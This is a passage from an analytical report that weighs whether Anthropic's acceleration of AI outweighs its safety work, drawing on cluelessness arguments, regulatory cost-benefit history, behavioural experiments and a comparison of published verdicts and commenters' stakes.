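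Greaves considers three rules for acting on such beliefs:

- A liberal rule permits any action unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set. Supporting the company and opposing it would both be permissible.
- A restrictive rule forbids any action that some alternative beats under even one distribution. Supporting and opposing would both be forbidden.
- On the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either action is permissible.

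She thinks the supervaluational rule best captures people's discomfort with such choices, but she isn't sure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people live with some arbitrary judgement there.

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that impartial concern for everyone's good gives no reason to prefer any action over any other. He argues that to prefer one action on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealized version of ourselves would find its total consequences better. In his view, our understanding is too coarse to say what that idealized self would conclude, because many possible consequences haven't occurred to us. He thinks other values, such as honesty, can still guide us.

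One reply is that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out, since we don't know which way they point. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction is different from having reason to think the two sides are exactly equal. Another reply rejects the set of distributions. *Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions*, a forum post, proposes estimating a distribution for each uncertain quantity, combining them and choosing the action with the highest expected value. A commenter pointed out that the individual estimates may feel or be arbitrary, which is the problem that started the disagreement. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the argument for cluelessness to radical scepticism about the external world, which nobody can refute, though we can still reasonably bet on our best chance of being right.

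This report's question is narrower than DiGiovanni's. He considers all consequences, however distant, whereas a net verdict here covers only the chance of a catastrophe, so fewer unknown effects matter. Someone could therefore accept his argument about the far future and still think that evidence could establish whether a company raises or lowers that chance. They would first have to narrow the range for the value of a month. In the invented case, the verdict is positive under every distribution if that value can't exceed about 0.2 points.

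Imprecise beliefs may also allow verdicts that come in degrees. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in an August 2026 online competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), proposed a way to score them. His score is the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges, divided by the sum of half of each range's width. The ranges stop overlapping when the score reaches 1 or −1. Suppose we compare the invented company with a world without it, which has a net effect of exactly zero. The company's midpoint is −0.05 and half its range's width is 0.30, so the score is about −0.17, a slight leaning against the company. Plain averaging leaned slightly towards it, because the bell curve gave less weight to high values of a month than Vinding's midpoint does.

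In the winning essay, Elliott Thornley argued that people with imprecise beliefs can at least rule out any option that is not best under at least one distribution in the set. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, liked the argument but thought that being best under a single distribution was very weak support for an option. For example, continuing to work for "a relatively responsible AI lab" might be the best choice under one distribution but terrible under another, where the best choice is leaving to campaign for a pause. The judges did not award the largest prize, worth up to $50,000, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds, though one of the three judges was DiGiovanni himself.

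## What happens in other fields when costs are measured and benefits are not?

Government agencies have compared priced costs with hard-to-price benefits for more than forty years, and researchers have since checked some of their estimates. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how people treat quantities they find hard to judge. This evidence shows which mistakes people make and in which direction, though none of it concerns a catastrophe that has never happened.

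### Benefits without a price

The equipment companies buy to comply with a clean-air rule has a price, but the illness and early deaths the rule prevents do not. In 1981 President Reagan ordered US agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still in force. *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer* (McCabe, 2026) points out that the 1993 order also requires agencies to consider costs and benefits that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

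The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, gives detailed instructions in Circular A-4. The version in force dates from September 2003. President Biden's OMB replaced it in November 2023, but on 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget director to revoke the new version and bring back the old one, in *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*. Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, dates the revocation to February 2025. Scholars haven't settled whether the circular should be updated. Cordes (2026) still favors an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

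Under the 2003 circular, agencies should describe important effects they can't express in money and work out how large those effects would have to be to change the result. The proposed guidelines also told agencies not to use such effects as "trump cards" when the measured net benefits overwhelmingly favored one option. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* objected that agencies would have to express a benefit in money if they wanted it to count at all.

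Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) made a broader version of this criticism in *Pricing the Priceless*. They argued that most of these studies are "complete cost-incomplete benefit" studies, because equipment has a market price while a healthy child or a surviving species does not, and analysts in effect assign zero value to whatever they can't price. In a pamphlet of the same title, Heinzerling and Ackerman (2002) said that cost-benefit analysis repeatedly gives biased and misleading results.

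Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, is the best-known defender of quantification. He argues that without numbers, people spend heavily on vivid dangers and neglect dull ones that kill more people. But in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), he wrote that agencies sometimes can't put a figure on a benefit, such as privacy or dignity. He recommended asking how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule, though he thought this helps only when the agency has an upper or lower bound on the benefit, or a comparable case to reason from.

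In the 1980s, opponents of cost-benefit analysis thought it was inevitably biased against regulation. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), economists got better at measuring health and environmental benefits, and people came to see the method as supporting stricter rules. So the bias was real, but it shrank as researchers learned how many asthma attacks and early deaths a given amount of pollution causes. They could learn this because pollution harms many people every year.

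The omission returned in January 2026, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on health benefits in a rule on nitrogen oxide from gas turbines but went on reporting companies' costs and savings. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi write in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (2026) that the agency's reason was uncertainty, including about how strongly pollution affects health and about the value of preventing an early death. They expect health to become less prominent in decisions as a result. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), which defends the agency, notes that the EPA will still report how much pollution its rules prevent, and that the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against health benefits in dollars.

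The defense shows that pollution rules can survive the change, but the agency still clearly left out a benefit because its range is wide. Benefits can also be claimed without being measured. In October 2025, an OMB official listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". An unmeasured benefit can therefore be ignored or accepted without challenge, depending on who decides how to treat it.

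### When the measured side is wrong

Cost estimates can be inaccurate even when the costs have prices. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared agencies' predictions for 28 rules with the findings of later studies. The agencies had overestimated the total cost for 14 rules and underestimated it for only three.

An earlier version of the paper, by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), covered 25 rules and broke down the errors. They counted a prediction as accurate if the later figure fell within the prediction's stated range or within 25% of it.

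| What the agency predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or exposure removed | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Some of the overestimates came from ignoring how people adapt. Officials setting a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three. Power companies also found that the equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from their smoke caught about 95% of it, rather than the expected 80–85%.

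Other cost estimates were too high because the rule did less than planned. After the 1976 standard for coke ovens, industry spent far less than predicted, mainly because many plants did not comply fully. Workers also got less protection, so the agency had overestimated both the cost and the benefit. Correcting only the cost would have made the rule look better than it was.

These figures also cover only direct costs. Agencies usually leave out effects such as discouraged investment, and Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole economy in which the long-run cost of regulation is 30–50% higher than the direct spending. Even the later figures depend on a guess about what would have happened without the rule. The sample is also small, because few people re-estimate a rule's costs after it takes effect. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton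 (2021) found that agencies' reviews of existing rules rarely include a fresh comparison of costs and benefits.

Estimates for public building projects usually err in the opposite direction. One study of eight US cities found that local officials had grossly overestimated how many people would ride new rail lines and underestimated what the lines would cost. Harrington and colleagues suggest that the errors differ because an agency and its contractors want a project to go ahead and have no wish to publicize rising costs, while companies facing a new rule usually want to stop or soften it. Those companies also supply much of the data behind the cost estimate and complain publicly if it is too low.

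### Break-even analysis

A break-even analysis starts from the measured cost and asks how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to equal it. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to counter-terrorism in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) and related papers. They estimated that by about 2010 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nobody knew how many attacks that money prevented, so they solved for the number:

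n = C ÷ (L × R)

C is the extra yearly cost, L is the loss from one successful attack, and R is the share of the risk that the extra spending removes. The result, n, is the number of attacks that would have to succeed each year without security measures for the extra spending to pay for itself.

Mueller and Stewart put the loss from a car bomb like the one that failed to go off in Times Square in 2010 at $100 million. They assumed that the extra spending removes 45% of the risk, which gives a benefit of $45 million per attack. The $75 billion a year would therefore break even only if there were 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day. The country had experienced nothing like that rate before the spending rose, so they concluded that attacks of this size could not justify the money.

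The method let them reach a conclusion without estimating how many attacks the spending had prevented. They only had to judge whether a threshold was believable. When the threshold is far beyond anything in the record, people who disagree about how many attacks were prevented can still agree on the conclusion.

However, the method still depends on guesses about how much risk the spending removes and how much an attack costs. If the extra spending removes only 4.5% of the risk, the threshold rises tenfold, to nearly 17,000 attacks a year. If instead each attack costs $200 billion, roughly what they assumed for a repeat of 11 September, the threshold falls to 0.8 a year, or one attack every 14 months. The threshold is absurdly high for car bombs and still high for the largest attacks. People who defend the spending as protection against something even worse could make the threshold as low as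 they liked by assuming a large enough loss.

The same calculation works for an AI company once someone converts its months of acceleration into risk. Suppose a company brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and its safety work addresses a danger responsible for 5 percentage points of risk. Longterm Wiki's guesses for how much risk a month is worth range from less than 0.01 to 0.33 points. At 0.01, the harm is 0.03 points, and the company breaks even if its safety work has a 0.6% chance of removing the danger when nothing else would have. At 0.33, the harm is about 1 point, and the company needs a 20% chance to break even.

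Many people would find 0.6% easy to believe and 20% very hard, so the method can't settle whether this company does net good or net harm, but it does show which number to argue about. Someone who thinks the chance is about 2% should conclude that the company does net harm if a month is worth more than 0.033 points, and net good if it is worth less. Sunstein's condition is the harder one to meet. Mueller and Stewart could compare their threshold with decades of attacks, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare this threshold with.

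### Attributes that are easy to judge

Unlike agencies, most people who judge an AI company don't follow written instructions. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee studied how people weigh attributes informally by asking them to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and to say what they would pay. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

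| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw only one dictionary | $24 | $20 |
| People who saw both | $19 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a dictionary, but a torn cover is clearly a defect. People who saw only one dictionary therefore gave the cover more weight, even though the number of entries matters more for looking things up. When people saw both dictionaries, they could compare the number of entries, and the preference reversed.

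In another experiment, Hsee described CD players by how many discs they held and by their sound distortion, a percentage that means nothing to most buyers. People's preference again depended on whether they saw one player or two. The reversal disappeared when he told them the best and worst distortion figures on the market, which suggests that they had neglected distortion because they had no scale for judging it.

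Hsee's related finding has held up in a large replication. In a 1998 study, people who imagined a friend giving them a $45 scarf rated the friend as more generous than did people who imagined getting a $55 coat, because $45 is expensive for a scarf and $55 is cheap for a coat. *Many Labs 2* (2018), in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 earlier studies, ran this one with more than 7,000 people and found a difference of 0.78 standard deviations between the groups, slightly larger than the original 0.69. This is good evidence that isolated judgements depend on easy comparisons, but because the replication tested only the scarf and the coat, it is weaker evidence about how much weight people would give to something as unfamiliar as a fraction of a percentage point of catastrophic risk.

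### Uncertainty as an excuse

Hsee's participants had nothing to gain from misjudging a dictionary. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested how people respond to uncertainty when it could benefit them. Each chooser could take $6 and leave an anonymous partner $1, or they could both get $5. Of 19 choosers, 14 (74%) took the equal split.

Other choosers faced the same $6 or $5 for themselves, but did not know what their partner would get. Half the time the payments were as before, and half the time the $6 option was also better for the partner. Choosers could click a button to find out for free, but 14 of 32 didn't. Among the 16 whose partners really would lose from the $6 option, only six (38%) chose the equal split. Apparently, many people who had seemed to care about fairness cared more about avoiding the knowledge that they were being unfair.

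Those groups are small, but later studies found the same pattern with a smaller effect. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covered experiments with more than 6,500 participants. When people could decide whether to see free information about how their choice affected others, about 40% avoided it, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received the information automatically. Vu and colleagues attributed this only partly to people looking for an excuse to act selfishly, since some participants probably didn't bother to click.

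Christine Exley's *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016) separated excuses for not giving from an ordinary dislike of risk. Participants valued lotteries that might pay them and lotteries that might pay a charity. To compare the two kinds on one scale, Exley first measured how much money for the charity each person considered as good as a fixed sum for themselves.

When people chose between a lottery for a charity and certain money for the charity, they treated the risk much as they treated risk to their own money. When the certain money was for themselves instead, they discounted the charity's lottery more heavily. When they had to give up certain money for the charity to get a lottery of their own, they became more tolerant of risk. The lotteries hadn't changed, so the participants' general attitude to risk can't explain the difference.

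In Exley's experiment, people knew the probabilities. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval found in 2020 that people also used unknown probabilities as an excuse not to give, to about the same extent. They found more of this behavior when the cost of a donation was unclear than when its benefit was. Their study is the closer parallel for AI, where nobody knows the probabilities.

### Which way these findings point for an AI company

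| Finding | Predicted error about safety work | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies drop benefits they can't price | Undervalued | Well to verdicts that add up numbers, but few do |
| Predicted costs of rules are usually too high | Undervalued relative to the harm | Weakly, because indirect effects may be much larger for AI |
| Promoters of public projects underestimate costs and overestimate benefits | Overvalued | Fairly well to companies' own forecasts |
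| People neglect attributes they have no scale for | Undervalued, unless an easy substitute stands in for it | Moderately, since the experiments involved consumer goods and gifts |
| People use uncertainty as an excuse | Overvalued by those who gain from the company, undervalued by rivals who would have to pay for safeguards | Well for the direction, not for the size |

The regulatory evidence on costs is the hardest to apply to AI. The closest parallel is Christiano's argument that spending catches up after a delay, so a forecast that leaves out how others adjust will overstate a company's acceleration. But the removal test is more like an agency's count of direct costs, because it leaves out the effect on rivals. For regulation, the omitted effects added perhaps a third to a half to the direct costs, but for Anthropic they could be many times larger than the direct effect.

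Hsee's findings suggest that people would undervalue safety work if they compared "three months faster" with "0.2 points safer", because a month is easier to understand than a point of risk. But people rarely see safety work described as a change in risk. They see papers, published policies and promises, which are easy to count but may be a poor guide to how much risk the work removed. A company with a long safety policy may get the same advantage as the dictionary with the clean cover. Providing a scale solved the problem for the CD players, but for AI that would require a credible range for how much risk any safety work has ever removed, which nobody has.

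The excuse experiments apply most directly to people who would lose something if they reached an unfavorable verdict. An employee who would have to give up a salary or an investor who would have to sell can treat the uncertain harm of acceleration as a reason to carry on. A company that never tried to find out how much its launches speed up its competitors would resemble the participants who didn't press the button. Most of these studies involved a few dollars and anonymous partners, so they can't show how strong the effect is when the sums are much larger and colleagues, journalists and critics are watching. The effect could be weaker under public scrutiny or stronger with more money at stake.

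Rivals can use uncertainty in the same way. A safeguard costs them money now and has an uncertain benefit to the world, the same combination that led Exley's participants to value the charity's lottery less. This would make rivals slower to adopt a safety method, which lowers both its real benefit and people's estimate of it.

The errors in the table don't cancel out, because different people make them. Someone with no stake in the company who counts only dated events is likely to undervalue safety work, and someone whose job depends on the company is likely to overvalue it. Averaging their estimates would be unbiased only if the two errors were the same size.

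## Do published verdicts on Anthropic lean one way?

Published verdicts on Anthropic offer a rough test of whether outsiders and people with a stake lean in opposite directions. Most are posts and comments on online forums about AI risk. Only Longterm Wiki, the source of the earlier guesses about what a month's delay is worth, has added up harms and benefits in a single unit.

### A verdict in dollars

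In the wiki's model of Anthropic, the company's safety research is worth $75–200 million a year and its acceleration of AI does $0.5–5 billion of harm a year. The base case is a net loss of $2.4 billion a year. The benefits would have to be 11 times as large to offset the harm, which implies benefits of about $240 million and harm of about $2.6 billion.

The wiki is something between an official reference work and a personal project. Its creator relies heavily on Claude to write the pages, at a cost of $3 to $6 for a basic one, so Anthropic's own product drafted this verdict against Anthropic. The creator wants the pages to reflect roughly the median view among longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) and warns that any percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The −$2.4 billion figure is therefore closer to Claude's guess at what longtermists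 believe than to a measurement.

The value given to safety research is close to what Anthropic spends on it. Work is commonly valued at cost when nobody sells the result, and statisticians have often measured the output of public schools and hospitals this way. But if a dollar of safety research is always worth a dollar, no research can justify a company whose harm is larger than its research budget. The harm figure, by contrast, is an estimate of consequences. Unlike leaving the benefit out, this method gives a number for both benefit and harm, so a reader may not notice that nobody estimated what the research achieves.

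The two ranges alone can't produce a positive total. Even at the ends most favorable to Anthropic, $200 million of research against $500 million of harm leaves a loss of $300 million. With the rest of the base case unchanged, safety research would have to be worth 13 to 33 times the wiki's figure for the total to break even. A return that high isn't absurd for research that might prevent a catastrophe, but the model contains no argument for or against it.

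The wiki also labels its optimistic case clearly positive, but the entries add up to −$50 million. That loss is tiny compared with the range for acceleration, which is $4.5 billion wide, so the case is effectively a tie. A careful human editor would probably have caught the mismatch, which is a reason to trust the other figures less.

Stating everything in dollars hides a larger problem. Suppose each life is worth $1 million, far less than the figure US agencies use, and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. One percentage point of catastrophic risk is then worth $80 trillion. According to the wiki's page on delay, a month of delay today is worth 0.17 points or more, or about $14 trillion. A company would then do $2.6 billion of harm by bringing dangerous AI forward by less than nine minutes, or by about 14 hours if the catastrophe killed only one person in a hundred.

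The benefit is just as small. At $80 trillion per point of risk, $200 million of safety research removes 0.0000025 points. The wiki's two pages can't both be right unless the dollar figures measure something other than lives lost in a catastrophe. That leaves the ratio of 11 to 1, which depends heavily on valuing research at cost.

### What the critics count

In 2025 a long-standing organizer of AI safety research programs published an essay arguing that Anthropic's founders had acted as moderate accelerationists from the start. Much of the essay concerns their years at OpenAI. Drawing on a journalist's book about the company, the essayist wrote that Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Colleagues had argued for scaling up more gradually.

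The essayist also argued that nobody else would have built a product like ChatGPT soon, and guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought one forward by at least a few years. Google's leaders turned down a request from their head of AI research to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT came out. A Chinese researcher told the journalist that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without first explaining what it would be good for.

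That guess is the essay's only estimate of time, and it concerns a product. Karnofsky objected in 2023 that an earlier product doesn't make transformative AI arrive earlier by the same number of months, and his objection fully applies here. The guess also covers OpenAI as a whole, including people who never joined Anthropic. The essayist acknowledged that others had directed the scaling too, and told anyone who joined Anthropic later that the essay was probably not about their work.

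The essay deliberately gives technical safety research little or no weight, because its author thought that no safety progress at Anthropic or before it was groundbreaking enough to make up for the speed-up, and that artificial general intelligence cannot be controlled well enough to stay safe. Anyone who accepts the second claim should put the safety benefit of alignment research near zero. Readers who doubt it will learn little about the benefit from the essay, which its author says is not a balanced analysis.

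His treatment of replaceability is more open to challenge. He treated the harm as hard to replace because, he argued, no other company was ready to scale language models. He treated the safety work as easy to replace because he thought customers and regulators would have made any company that got there first train its models to behave acceptably. Both claims have some evidence behind them, since Google did hold back and Microsoft did adjust its Bing chatbot after a public outcry. But the claim about safety covers only polite behavior in a product, the kind of safety work that companies have the most commercial reason to do.

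A second critic, writing to Anthropic's employees, gave no numbers. He argued that Anthropic's part in the race makes everyone die sooner and with higher probability. He valued some of Anthropic's safety research, mainly as evidence that alignment is hard. He based his case on the company's conduct. Two early investors, or people close to them, came away from conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to this. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as setting a new standard.

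By Epoch AI's index, that release moved the frontier forward by about three weeks, so it is weak evidence of acceleration, though it may still matter to whether people should believe Anthropic's other assurances. The critic's complaint about lobbying could matter more. He accused the company of working to weaken safety laws, including SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against critical harms. An employee who had supported the bill replied that writing the ideas of 2023 into detailed rules would have been a serious mistake. If the critic is right, one of the routes in the formula for B has a negative value. Nobody has estimated its size, so a verdict that counts only measured harms would omit it, which favors Anthropic.

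### A score for each dollar

In one forum thread, a participant asked others to score AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with the worst company at −100 and a good one above zero. One person gave an average company −100 and Anthropic −75. He thought most companies cared about 10% as much about safety as they should, and Anthropic about 15%. He believed Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control was a bit less likely to kill everyone. He also saw a substantial chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company, because its reputation for safety might give people false comfort and prevent good regulation.

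These scores have no unit, so all they convey is that a dollar spent by Anthropic does three-quarters as much harm as a dollar spent elsewhere. That is compatible with a favorable verdict. If investors would otherwise have given the money to an average company, Anthropic has replaced a −100 with a −75. Let q be the share of Anthropic's dollars that would have gone to average companies without it:

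Net effect of a dollar = −75 + 100q

The result is positive when q is above 75%. Karnofsky expects the remaining companies to take all the investment if the safety-minded withdraw, which would put q close to 100%, so he could accept both of the commenter's scores and still think Anthropic does good. The commenter didn't say which alternative he had in mind. If his −75 already allows for the money going elsewhere, adding 100q would count that twice.

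Another person in the thread said his estimates spanned orders of magnitude but were all negative. He thought Anthropic might do more damage than OpenAI because it persuades people who worry about catastrophe to sell out and keep quiet. Such an effect would not show up in release dates or safety papers.

### What the defenders count

In July 2025, Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours a favorable verdict on Anthropic, but he estimated neither its acceleration of AI nor its safety benefit. He said that a few years earlier he had feared Anthropic would have to choose between being irrelevant and behaving like everyone else, and hadn't been sure a company could both compete at the frontier and put safety first. He now thought Anthropic was doing both, though he added that this might not last. The closest he came to measuring the benefit was saying that Anthropic's precautions against chemical and biological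 weapons were having a big effect on that risk.

He also said that when all the safety staff leave a company, it tends to move people from capabilities work to replace them. If he is right, rivals rebuild part of what they lose when safety researchers join Anthropic, so gathering them in one place does less harm. But it also means that safety researchers' work at any company is easier to replace than it looks, which weakens the case for every company's safety team, including Anthropic's.

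An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied to the 2025 essay, saying he considered the company an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. He thought many of the essay's facts were wrong but didn't have time for a detailed answer, and some of his reasons were not public. Outsiders can give his opinion some weight because he sees more than they do, but they can't check it.

One investor in Anthropic's first funding round defended his investment in the comments. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start if he had refused. He spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, and noted that this money is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when the shares are worth most. He said that a world in which he had declined isn't obviously better.

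This is a defense of an investment, and it would hold even if Anthropic were harmful. If others would have supplied the money, his contribution to the acceleration of AI is close to zero, however much the company contributes. He accepted that the criticism was fair under a test that judges a choice by what would happen if everyone who reasons similarly made it. Karnofsky rejects that test for AI because he thinks the people racing hardest don't reason as he does and would not quit if he did.

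A commenter answering the appeal to employees gave the most quantitative defense. He put the world's spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion and on AI safety at $0.1 billion, without giving a source for either. On those figures, a company that adds similar effort to both should speed up safety research by a far larger proportion. He thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive at those spending levels but die if they were $210 billion for capabilities and $1 billion for safety.

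His example raises capabilities spending by 5% and safety spending tenfold. By the earlier rough check, 5% more resources would bring dangerous AI forward by about 13 days. To make up for that over five years, a company would need to supply only 0.7% of the useful safety work, and in his example the new money would be 90% of all safety spending. The defense looks overwhelming as long as the money produces useful safety work.

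The commenter's opponent argued that a bigger budget hardly speeds up alignment, because alignment needs a series of insights that each depend on the one before. The commenter pointed out that capabilities research had also got nowhere for decades, until the hardware caught up. His opponent replied that since 2006, capabilities researchers had produced an advance every few years that nearly everyone in the field recognized as a breakthrough, while alignment researchers had worked for about two decades without producing one. The commenter answered that stopping an AI from killing people might require solving only a single very hard problem, so researchers could go from having no idea how to do it to having a very good idea.

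### The verdicts side by side

Christiano also belongs in the comparison, although he was judging his own work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He estimated in days and weeks how much the work had sped up AI, described its benefit without numbers, and still concluded that the work had done good.

| Who | Given a number | Left in words | Verdict | Stake or prior commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
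| Longterm Wiki | Acceleration, and safety research at about its cost | What the research achieves | −$2.4 billion a year | Written by Claude to reflect longtermist opinion |
| 2025 essay | ChatGPT-like product at least a few years earlier | Safety benefit, judged close to nil | Strongly negative | Thinks controlling AGI is infeasible; had opposed scaling policies |
| Appeal to employees | Nothing | Both sides | Negative | Thinks alignment is hard; campaigns for staff to leave capabilities work |
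| Forum commenter | An overall score, −75 against −100 | Both sides | Negative, but better than average | None stated |
| Second scorer in that thread | Nothing beyond "orders of magnitude" | Both sides | Negative, perhaps worse than OpenAI | None stated |
| Commenter on spending | Money spent on each side | Whether money buys safety | Positive, tentatively | None stated |
| Karnofsky | Nothing | Both sides | Positive | Employee; married to a co-founder |
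| Employee since 2021 | Nothing | Both sides | Strongly positive | Job |
| Early investor | Nothing | Both sides | Not obviously better without his money | Shares; funds AI safety |
| Christiano, on his own work | Acceleration | Safety benefit | Positive | His own research; later a trustee of Anthropic |

These ten people cared enough to publish a view, mostly on the same forums, where they read and answer one another, so they are not a representative sample of informed opinion. They also judge different things, including a company, its founders, a purchase of shares and a research technique. There is no agreed true value to compare their verdicts with, so even if all ten had been negative, they might have been right.

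### Does counting the harm make the verdict negative?

If people treated an unmeasured benefit as zero, verdicts with a figure only for the harm should be negative. In the table's two such verdicts, the 2025 essayist came out against Anthropic's founders, but Christiano came out in favor of his own work. The two verdicts with figures for both harm and benefit also differ, as do those with figures for neither.

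For the essayist and Christiano, the size of the estimated acceleration seems to matter more than the fact that someone estimated it. Christiano thought his work had sped up AI by a few days, so a modest benefit was enough to outweigh that. The essayist estimated years, and said no later action could have made up for them. Karnofsky also came to view careful labs more favorably after ChatGPT's release, when one more company had less to speed up.

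Measurability does seem to have affected the wiki. The company's research budget is on record but the value of its research isn't, so the wiki's sum uses the budget instead. People who write their verdicts in words can't make this mistake, but they can make others, such as listing a company's safety projects without asking what each one changed.

### Does the verdict follow beliefs about alignment?

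The harshest critics in the table think alignment is very hard, while Karnofsky is more hopeful. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity is handling AI about as badly as possible but will probably get a happy ending anyway. He said he has tried and failed to understand a view he calls the logistic success curve, in which safety work makes almost no difference until it passes a critical threshold and then makes nearly all the difference.

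The estimated benefit of a company's safety work depends on how likely catastrophe would be without it. Suppose the work multiplies the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 1.5. A 50% chance of avoiding it would rise to 60%, while a 1% chance would rise to about 1.5%. A pessimist and a moderate can therefore agree about the quality of the company's work and still differ twentyfold on how much risk it removes.

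Pessimism should shrink the harm as well, though, because extra months of hopeless research are worth little. The person who thought safety money bought nothing still valued each extra month, because a ban on AI research might happen in it. Most of his hope lay in somebody gaining enough power to impose one, and he thought alignment would have about a 70% chance of success if AI development stopped for 150 years. A critic needs a separate, political reason like this to combine a high h with a negligible B.

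Karnofsky doesn't think the months are worthless either, and he hopes campaigners for strict international regulation succeed. He disagrees with the critics about how many months are at stake. He expects only a slight slowdown without Anthropic, while the essayist thinks the founders' choices sped AI up by years. So although the critics are gloomier about alignment, much of their disagreement with Karnofsky is about how replaceable Anthropic is. The scores of −75 and −100 had the same weakness, since changing q was enough to reverse their sign.

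### Does the verdict follow interest?

Four of the five people in the table with no stated stake in Anthropic gave a negative verdict, while none of the three with a job at Anthropic or money in it did. These counts leave out the wiki, which isn't a person, and Christiano, who was judging something else. If stakes and verdicts were unrelated, there would be about a 7% chance that all four negative verdicts came from people with no stated stake. Choosing different commenters from the same threads would change that figure.

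Even if the pattern is real, it has two possible causes. A stake may improve a person's opinion of the company, or a good opinion may lead a person to acquire a stake. Direct evidence of the second comes from another person in the discussion of the 2025 essay, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he thought its activities increased the risk and because he wanted to avoid becoming biased in its favor. Similarly, employees who change their minds tend to leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, so those who stay are mostly the ones who still approve.

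Karnofsky's history helps separate the two causes a little. He was already married to an Anthropic co-founder in 2022, when he was much more negative about careful labs than he was a year later, so the connection alone didn't determine his opinion. But the money was growing over the same years. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, his interviewer put the family's stake in the tens of millions of dollars, possibly the hundreds, and Anthropic's value has since risen enormously. Karnofsky called the concern totally legitimate and said that people shouldn't trust him, though he doesn't feel that he cares about the money. He also thought that financial incentives were not completely different in kind from ideology or personal history, which distort most people's views.

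That applies to the critics, who have their own commitments. The essayist had publicly argued against responsible scaling policies before he judged the company that introduced one. The critic who wrote the appeal had asked Anthropic's staff to stop work on capabilities. Someone who has campaigned against a company for years would find it awkward to conclude that it does good, although he would not lose money by doing so.

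Deciding in advance what would change the verdict helps protect against both kinds of bias. Before he started, the employee who joined in 2021 wrote down some events that would make him quit, and he added others as new policies appeared. The list includes a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, without a good replacement. He also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay.

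After Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, another commenter asked him what would count as a violation if that didn't. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so his rule, read literally, may not have applied. The appeal to employees had asked them to make a similar commitment by naming the evidence that would make them leave. No critic in the table published a list of things Anthropic could do that would make them think it was reducing the risk.
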